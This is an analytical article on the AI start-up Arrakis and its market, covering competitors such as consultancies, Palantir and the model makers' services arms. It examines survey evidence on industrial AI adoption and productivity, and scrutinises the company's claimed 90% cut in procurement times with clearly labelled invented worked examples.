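The ERP vendors SAP and Oracle compete for the same tasks by selling agents inside their own software. Those agents are well suited to the ERP system but less useful when the answer is in a supplier's email or another company's software, which leaves an opening for Arrakis.

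### Consultancies and smaller start-ups

Kahn names Accenture and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) among the firms moving fast into industrial AI. Quintanilla told Kahn that consultancies have less reason to automate work because they often still gain by charging for consultants' hours or outsourced labour. Accenture, for example, runs finance and purchasing operations for clients under outsourcing contracts. If it charges by the number of people who process invoices, an AI agent that does half their work would reduce its revenue.

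He also dislikes the large "process transformation" projects that consultancies sell. He said the pitch "sounds very sexy on paper" and can lift a company's share price in the short term. Starting with one small job, as Arrakis does, is safer, but some problems need a bigger project. If a company's five factories use different part numbers for the same bolt, an agent can't help much until the company settles on one list.

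The incentive problem comes from the contract more than from the type of firm. Consultancies can agree to fixed prices or tie their fees to results, and Arrakis charges about half its fee whether or not it hits the target. Consultancies have also changed what they sell. BCG has a division, BCG X, that builds software for clients. Anthropic lists Accenture, Deloitte and PwC as partners that bring Claude to the world's largest companies, while Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey have invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company. Consultancies therefore both help the model makers find customers and compete with them for the same work.

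Several start-ups aim at narrower parts of the market. Magentic, also in London, builds AI for procurement, where Arrakis has publicised its best result. Accel has invested in both Ciridae and Arrakis. Venture firms usually avoid funding direct rivals, so Accel presumably expects the two to sell different things or find different customers.

Lumaril works on factory control systems, and Arrakis has not said that it does. Lumaril has reportedly raised $66 million at a valuation of $400 million, almost three times Arrakis's, and charges according to how much extra a factory produces. Extra output is a better measure than faster purchasing because a factory can sell it. But output also depends on demand, materials and maintenance, so Lumaril and its customers still need a fair baseline. Arrakis may encounter companies like Lumaril when it expands from its customers' headquarters to their field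 sites.

### Can a small independent company compete?

Money and staff give a rough idea of how far behind Arrakis starts.

| Company | Money | Staff | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | $37.5M raised; valued at $140M | About 15 in July 2026 | Agents for purchasing, finance and other operations |
| Prometheus | $18.2bn raised; valued at $41bn | About 250 | Tools for designing and making products |
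| PhysicsX | $300M in its latest round; valued at about $2.4bn | More than 300 | AI that replaces slow physics simulations |
| Palantir | Revenue of $4.5bn in 2025 | Thousands | Data platform with AI agents |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | More than $4bn | Hundreds of engineers | Custom systems on OpenAI's models |
| Ode | About $1.5bn | Undisclosed | Custom systems on Claude |
| AWS engineering unit | $1bn from Amazon | "Thousands" of engineers | Custom AI systems |

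The Prometheus total is the sum of the two rounds Axios reported, $6.2 billion and $12 billion. Sacra puts the total at $16.2 billion or more, and 宇航猿 puts it at about $14.5 billion. Even the lowest figure is almost 400 times what Arrakis has raised.

The money matters more when projects go wrong than it does for any single project. Five good engineers can install an agent for cash forecasting whoever employs them, but a company with $4 billion can lose money on 50 contracts and keep going. It could also copy Arrakis's pricing, because half of the fee on a few dozen contracts would be a minor risk. Hellman & Friedman and OpenAI both promise customers a focus on outcomes or measurable results, though neither has announced that its fees depend on them.

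Access to customers is a bigger advantage. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners "sponsor" more than 2,000 businesses. If 1% of them signed up, the Deployment Company would have 20 customers, four times as many as Arrakis had in July. Ode will begin with companies that its private equity investors own, many of them industrial, according to Forrester's *What Anthropic’s Two Recent Announcements Mean For Manufacturers*. A private equity firm can introduce Ode to a chief executive it appointed, and if the project succeeds, the firm profits from its stakes in both companies.

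That route is least useful for reaching family-controlled companies, where Quintanilla says he has made the most progress. Blackstone can't tell a family that owns a shipping line whom to hire. The consultancies know many such families, so Arrakis will still face competition, but it has a better chance there than at a company owned by one of Ode's investors. Sticking to family firms may be a better strategy than it first appears, at least while Arrakis is small.

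Arrakis isn't tied to one maker's models, which clearly distinguishes it from Ode and the OpenAI Deployment Company, whose engineers build on their parent companies' models. This gives it no advantage over its other competitors, since AWS rents out models from several makers, Palantir's platform works with more than one, and a consultancy can recommend whichever it likes. Arrakis's suppliers can also be rivals. The Next Web reports that Mistral, whose open-weight models Arrakis uses, recently bought the industrial AI company Emmi to improve its own offer to manufacturers. But Arrakis can switch models, so it doesn't depend on any one of these competitors.

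Almost every supplier promises speed. Quintanilla says Arrakis can deploy in weeks while older suppliers need months or years, but the head of AWS's new unit also made speed central to her pitch, and nobody has published times for comparable projects. A small company probably has its best chance of being faster when agreeing the contract, because its chief executive can accept unusual terms in an afternoon, while a large supplier's lawyers may take a month. Once the work begins, either supplier has to wait for the customer to give access to its data.

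Customers could have reasons to trust either Arrakis or AWS more. In July, a shipping company was one of Arrakis's five customers and could expect the start-up's chief executive to answer the phone, whereas at AWS it would be one of thousands. But AWS will almost certainly exist in five years, and a customer that lets a start-up's agents run its purchasing has to consider what happens if the start-up runs out of money. The customer could ask for the right to keep running the software if Arrakis closes.

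Many companies like Arrakis are eventually bought by larger ones. Tomoro, Northslope and Fractional AI all had engineers who knew how to install AI in big organisations, and the model makers' services companies moved to acquire all three within a few months. Arrakis, with its former Palantir staff, would be an obvious target. A sale might reward its investors well, but a customer who had chosen Arrakis for its independence could find itself working with OpenAI or Anthropic. The contract can protect the customer by letting it leave with its rules, connections and test cases if Arrakis is sold.

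## Is industry where AI pays most?

Arrakis justifies its choice of market with a claim made in both its press release and Kahn's article. Quintanilla says most AI investment has gone to "the 30% of workers behind a desk", while "the real ROI lies in the 70% running industrial operations". (ROI, or return on investment, is the gain from an investment relative to the amount spent.) He gives no source for either percentage. The 30/70 split is the easiest part of the claim to check, and it is wrong for the countries where Arrakis sells.

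### Who are the other 70%?

Kahn applies the claim to the whole economy, writing that many more jobs involve making and moving physical goods than finishing tasks in software. In official statistics from the mid-2020s, manufacturing, construction, mining, utilities, transport and warehousing together provide about 18% of payroll jobs in the United States. The share is just under a fifth in the UK and a little over a quarter in the EU. Even these figures are too high for Quintanilla's purpose, because they include industrial companies' accountants, lawyers and sales staff.

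Most people who work away from a desk are in other parts of the economy. Health and social care, shops, hotels and restaurants provide about a third of US jobs and a slightly smaller share of British ones. Counting nurses, shop assistants and cooks would help bring the total closer to 70%, but they don't run industrial operations, and Arrakis doesn't list their employers among its markets.

Quintanilla may have been thinking of a typical industrial company. It would not be unusual for a manufacturer to have 70% of its staff on the factory floor, in warehouses or out on repairs. If so, the figure is reasonable, but it describes his customers' staff and is little help in estimating the size of the market.

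A headcount doesn't show where the return is, either. Suppose a company has 30 desk workers and 70 operations workers, all on the same pay. If AI saves each desk worker 10% of their time, the company gains the equivalent of three people. It would gain as much by saving each operations worker only 4.3%, which is a good argument for Quintanilla's view. But an AI model can draft a forecast far more easily than it can fit a hinge or drive a forklift, so the 4.3% may be harder to reach than the 10%. In heavy industry, the largest gains may come from keeping machines running rather than from saving labour, because an extra day of running time for an expensive machine can be worth more than a month of a clerk's work.

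The work Arrakis has described, such as purchasing, is desk work. Its best-known project gives a shipping company's finance staff a better cash forecast. So far, Arrakis seems to be selling to the 30%, in companies that other AI suppliers may have neglected. This thesis is narrower and more believable than the one in the press release.

The claim about past investment is harder to judge, since neither the press release nor the interview gives a figure. It is probably true of chatbots and coding assistants. But factories were using other kinds of AI well before ChatGPT. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 23% of US manufacturing plants had at least some AI by 2021.

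### Which sectors use AI?

Office-based sectors are well ahead in AI use. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of US businesses were using AI in early May 2026. The share was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail.

Manufacturing is below the national average for AI use, according to *Census*, Modern Distribution Management's summary of the winter figures. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* uses the same national survey and puts manufacturing in the lower half of sectors, with construction, transport and agriculture lagging.

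These percentages count a two-person machine shop and an aircraft maker as one business each. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI, nearly twice the overall share. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses the bureau's survey from November 2025 to January 2026, puts AI use at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. It also reports that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or finance. Several of Arrakis's customers are large enough to be listed in New York, so an average made up mostly of small firms is a poor guide to them.

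Comparisons with earlier years also need care. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks whether a business uses AI in any business function, so a factory that uses AI only to draft invoices can answer yes.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms between November 2025 and January 2026 which of several AI technologies their firms used. In the United States, 78% of firms used at least one, compared with 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. A list of technologies probably reminds people of some they would otherwise forget. The researchers also gave larger firms more weight in every country except Australia. The order of sectors barely changes, though. In the UK, use was highest in finance and insurance and in professional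 and scientific services.

Industry may be catching up. In a chart of five large US sectors, the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows workers in finance and professional services using generative AI the most, but use growing fastest over the year in manufacturing. (Generative AI produces text, images or code, and includes the chatbots and agents built on language models.)

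### Untapped gains or poorer returns?

Industrial companies make little use of AI. They may be missing out on gains, in which case Arrakis should do well if it makes adoption easier. Or they may have looked at AI and concluded that they would gain less from it than a bank would, which would be a bad sign for Arrakis.

The reasons plant managers gave in 2021 fit both. McElheran and colleagues report that 43% said cost had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and 28% had trouble finding a use for it. Only 12% mentioned a lack of AI expertise at the plant. Models have become far more capable since then, and a supplier's engineers can help find a use. But if a manager can't find one, there may not be one.

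If industry has untapped gains from AI, industrial companies that adopt it should get results at least as good as adopters elsewhere. The best support for this comes from McKinsey's latest annual survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had cut costs there over the past year. The share was 38% in service operations, 37% in manufacturing and lower in every other function, down to 25%.

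This is encouraging for a company that sells purchasing agents, but most of the reported savings were 10% or less. McKinsey asked only people whose organisations already used AI in that function, and early adopters are often those with the most to gain. Supply chain management is also largely desk work, such as planning, ordering and tracking. The result therefore supports the idea of helping office staff in industrial companies better than it supports Quintanilla's 70%.

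In the British data in *Firm Data on AI*, the two sectors with the largest estimated gains from AI were both outside industry. Executives in information and communications estimated that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.8% over three years, and those in professional and scientific services estimated 0.5%. Information and communications firms expected a further 2.8% over the next three years, and construction firms expected much less.

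Even where the gains exist, companies may build the software themselves instead of buying it from an outside supplier. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 38% of respondents in energy and materials worked for organisations that had decided against buying a piece of software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. In advanced manufacturing, which includes aerospace and car making, the share was 27%. Arrakis is less exposed to this than many software companies, because connecting an agent to a 30-year-old ERP system is harder than replacing a simple application, but some of its potential customers will try to build their own agents.

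### How many agents reach production?

De Rycker argues that most AI projects in industry never reach production, when a company relies on the software for daily work. As evidence, she writes that "less than 10% of enterprises have moved agents into production at scale", but she doesn't name a source.

The closest match is McKinsey's *Building the foundations for agentic AI at scale*, which says that almost two in three companies have tried agents, but "fewer than 10 percent" use them widely enough to gain real value. De Rycker probably took the figure from there, directly or second-hand. McKinsey's source appears to be its own survey of June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025).

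If so, somebody seems to have changed what the number means. According to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, 23% of respondents in that survey said their organisations were scaling agents somewhere. That is the figure for whole enterprises, while the 10% is a ceiling for any single business function. A company that uses agents widely in IT and another that uses them widely in marketing both count towards the 23%, but each adds to the total for only one function.

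Another candidate is an earlier McKinsey statement, reported by Digital Commerce 360, that fewer than 10% of AI uses designed for a particular business function reach production. That is a share of projects, and one company may have dozens. A third candidate is a survey of 1,000 senior technology and data leaders, which Teradata's *New Research* (2026) publicised two weeks before Arrakis's announcement. *Most firms not ready for agentic AI, Teradata study finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 7% had agents delivering measurable results. The study identified poor data systems as the main obstacle, and Teradata, which commissioned it, sells data systems.

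By contrast, a slide by Harrington and Pratt (2026), analysts at the research firm IDC, shows that 53% of 2,296 respondents had agents in production in June 2025, just as McKinsey was beginning its survey. The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap, since a single working agent is enough to count as "in production".

| Survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Teradata, published July 2026 (Salivio) | Enterprises whose agents deliver measurable results | 7% |
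| McKinsey, mid-2025 (PPC Land) | Organisations scaling agents in any one function | 10% at most |
| McKinsey, mid-2025 (PPC Land) | Organisations scaling agents somewhere | 23% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Same, revenue below $1 billion | 22% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Same, revenue of $1 billion or more | 40% |
| IDC, June 2025 (Harrington and Pratt) | Organisations with agents in production | 53% |

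The 2026 figures are the most useful for judging Arrakis's market. Large organisations went from 27% to 40% in a year, while smaller ones stayed at 22%. De Rycker's "less than 10%" was well out of date by July 2026 and may never have been right. The lack of growth among smaller companies supports her argument better, because they are the least likely to have engineers who can do the work themselves.

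Agents are still rare in factories. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* points out that manufacturing came last among the business functions in McKinsey's 2026 survey, with 3% of respondents scaling agents there, against 12% in IT. But those shares are of all respondents, including banks, hospitals and consultancies that don't manufacture anything, so the share among companies with factories must be higher.

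Stopping a pilot isn't always a failure, because companies run trials to find out what works, and ending a bad one after six weeks saves money. In an undated survey by Deloitte, 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production. Whether that is a poor result depends on how many of the other pilots were worth continuing. De Rycker assumes that good projects fail for lack of clean data, integration and governance, which Arrakis can supply. Some surely do, but these percentages don't distinguish them from projects that would have lost money anyway.

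### What AI has done to productivity in factories

McElheran and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to produce the most detailed evidence on AI in American manufacturing. In a compulsory survey in 2021, the bureau asked plant managers about their use of AI, and 68% responded. The researchers linked the answers to each plant's output, staff, equipment and management methods. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017.

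All of this happened before companies had chatbots or agents based on language models. The AI in the study includes cameras that detect defects, warehouse vehicles that steer themselves, industrial robots that adapt to what they sense, and software that forecasts sales or schedules maintenance.

Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, measured by how much they produced from a given amount of labour, machinery and materials (total factor productivity). A plant whose AI use was one standard deviation above average, a fairly typical difference between plants, was 1.33% less productive than a similar plant with average use.

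That simple comparison could easily overstate AI's benefits, because well-run plants may adopt AI sooner and would have been productive without it. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers didn't. The second group used more AI. If AI expertise affects a plant's productivity only by leading it to use AI, any difference in productivity between the two groups must come from the AI. This method gave an estimated productivity loss of about 44% from using AI.

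A loss that large is hard to believe as a general result, and McElheran and colleagues say it applies only to plants that were on the verge of adopting AI and did so because they had the expertise. The method magnifies small errors, because the two groups differed only slightly in how much AI they used, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The 44% would also be wrong if plants with AI expertise differed in some other way that affects output.

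AI use was associated with faster growth later on. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because performance dips before it rises. However, the researchers didn't observe when each plant adopted AI, so they can't tell how long the dip lasts. The later figures also leave out firms that closed, some of which may have closed because of the dip.

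The dip seems to come from reorganising production. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most productivity, and about half of that loss was associated with dropping management routines that had worked, such as regular reviews of production targets.

This should worry Arrakis, which sells to long-established industrial firms and promises "measurable impact within weeks". An agent that fills in a cash forecast doesn't disturb a production line, so its headquarters projects may avoid most of the dip. The risk grows when the company moves into field operations, where an old plant's routines matter more. A customer's costs could then rise for a year or more before it gains anything, and a performance target due in three months would fall in the worst part of the curve.

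### What executives report

Newer surveys do cover generative AI, but they rely on people's estimates instead of company accounts. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% of executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. The average effect was a gain of 0.29%. This is approximate, because the researchers asked only whether an effect was small or large, and counted a small one as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. At a firm with sales of $300,000 per employee, a 0.29% gain would add $870 per employee.

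Firms most commonly used AI to generate text (41%), while 9% used robotics and 3% used autonomous vehicles. Agents weren't a separate category. Executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, so many of the firms counted as users may have barely started.

The executives expected a larger gain over the next three years, averaging 1.4%. Americans predicted 2.3%, the British 1.9% and Germans only 0.9%. Arrakis has so far sold mainly to conservative European companies, whose managers may therefore need more persuading than Americans would. Executives in the survey have a good record of forecasting their own sales a year ahead, but nobody yet knows whether they can forecast the effects of a new technology over three years as well.

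There is little other firm-level evidence from Europe. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that as of 2024 chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment, whether measured by worker or by workplace. The study didn't look specifically at industry, and chatbots that answer questions are very different from agents that place orders.

McKinsey's 2026 survey is the most recent and the only one here that covers agents in any depth. In May and June, 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations responded. Only 37% said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. McKinsey sells advice on AI and has invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company, so it has no obvious reason to make the results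 look disappointing.

| Study | Kind of AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues: US manufacturers, data from 2012 to 2022 | Machine vision, robots, forecasting and similar; no language models | Lower productivity at first, faster growth later |
| Yotzov and colleagues: executives in four countries, late 2025 to January 2026 | All kinds, most often text generation | 89% saw no effect on productivity; average gain of 0.29% |
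| Tinkoff and colleagues: respondents worldwide, mid-2026 | All kinds, including agents | 37% saw some gain in operating profit |

In the same McKinsey survey, 80% of people who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. Both results can be true, because saved time earns the company money only if employees use that time well. The best-measured gains for individuals have come from desk jobs such as customer support, writing and programming, partly because researchers can time a support call more easily than they can measure a depot manager's day.

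None of these studies tests AI agents in the purchasing and finance departments of industrial companies, which is what Arrakis sells. They do show that the gap between using AI and profiting from it is at least as large in factories as elsewhere. The best evidence for Arrakis would come from its own customers.

### The 90% cut in purchasing times

Arrakis has published one measured result, saying in its press release that customers are "reducing procurement cycle times by 90%". De Rycker repeats the figure. Neither names a customer or defines procurement cycle time, which often means the time from an employee's request to the purchase order, though some companies count until the goods arrive.

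A 90% cut is quite plausible if it covers only the time from request to order. Most of that time is spent waiting, because a form sits in a manager's inbox for a week, a part number is missing or a supplier hasn't replied. Even a simple agent that chased all of these every morning could cut 20 days to two.

Waiting costs a company much less than work does, though. In an invented example, a manufacturer places 3,000 orders a year, and the agent cuts the average time per order from 20 days to two. Staff time per order falls from an hour and a half to an hour, which saves $60,000 a year at $40 an hour. Mistaken orders rise from 1% to 2%, and each extra mistake costs $1,000. The agent costs $150,000 a year.

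| Invented figures, per year | No order is urgent | Five orders hold up a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Idle machine time avoided | $0 | $450,000 |
| Extra mistaken orders | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Cost of the agent | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| Net result | −$120,000 | +$330,000 |

In the second case, a machine that earns $5,000 a day stands idle until each of the five orders goes out, so saving 18 days on each is worth $450,000. Whether the same 90% cut loses money or makes a good deal of it therefore depends on five orders out of 3,000. A well-run factory would already have placed those five orders by phone, so the cut would lose money, as in the first case.

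The customer may also notice a smaller improvement than 90%. If suppliers take 60 days to deliver, the whole wait for a part falls from 80 days to 62, or by 22.5%. The company could still benefit by keeping fewer spare parts. Under a common textbook rule, the extra stock needed to cover unexpected demand varies with the square root of the waiting time, so it could fall by about 12%. On $5 million of such stock, that would free a one-time $600,000 in cash, but only if the company decides to run the stock down.

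The choice of orders can distort the figure too. If 40% of orders are routine and take five days, and the other 60% are complicated and take 30, the average is 20 days. An agent then handles only the routine orders and finishes them in two days. Comparing that with the old average gives a cut of 90%. But the time for routine orders has fallen by only 60%, and the average for all orders has fallen by 6%, from 20 days to 18.8.

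Nothing suggests that Arrakis made this mistake. A reader simply can't rule it out, or turn the 90% into money, without some further facts:

- The baseline in days, and whether the clock stops at the order or at delivery. A cut from 20 days to two is worth more than one from ten hours to one.
- The number and type of orders. A result from 40 orders for office supplies may not carry over to 4,000 orders for aircraft parts.
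- The error rate before and after, including wrong quantities, duplicate orders and prices above what the buyer could have got elsewhere.
- How long the improvement has lasted, and whether Arrakis's engineers were still there. The company was barely six months old when it announced the result, so it can't have covered a full year of orders.

It would also help to know how many of the five customers use the purchasing agent, since The Next Web attributes the result to only one. Arrakis probably already has much of this information, because it needs the data to collect its performance-based fees.
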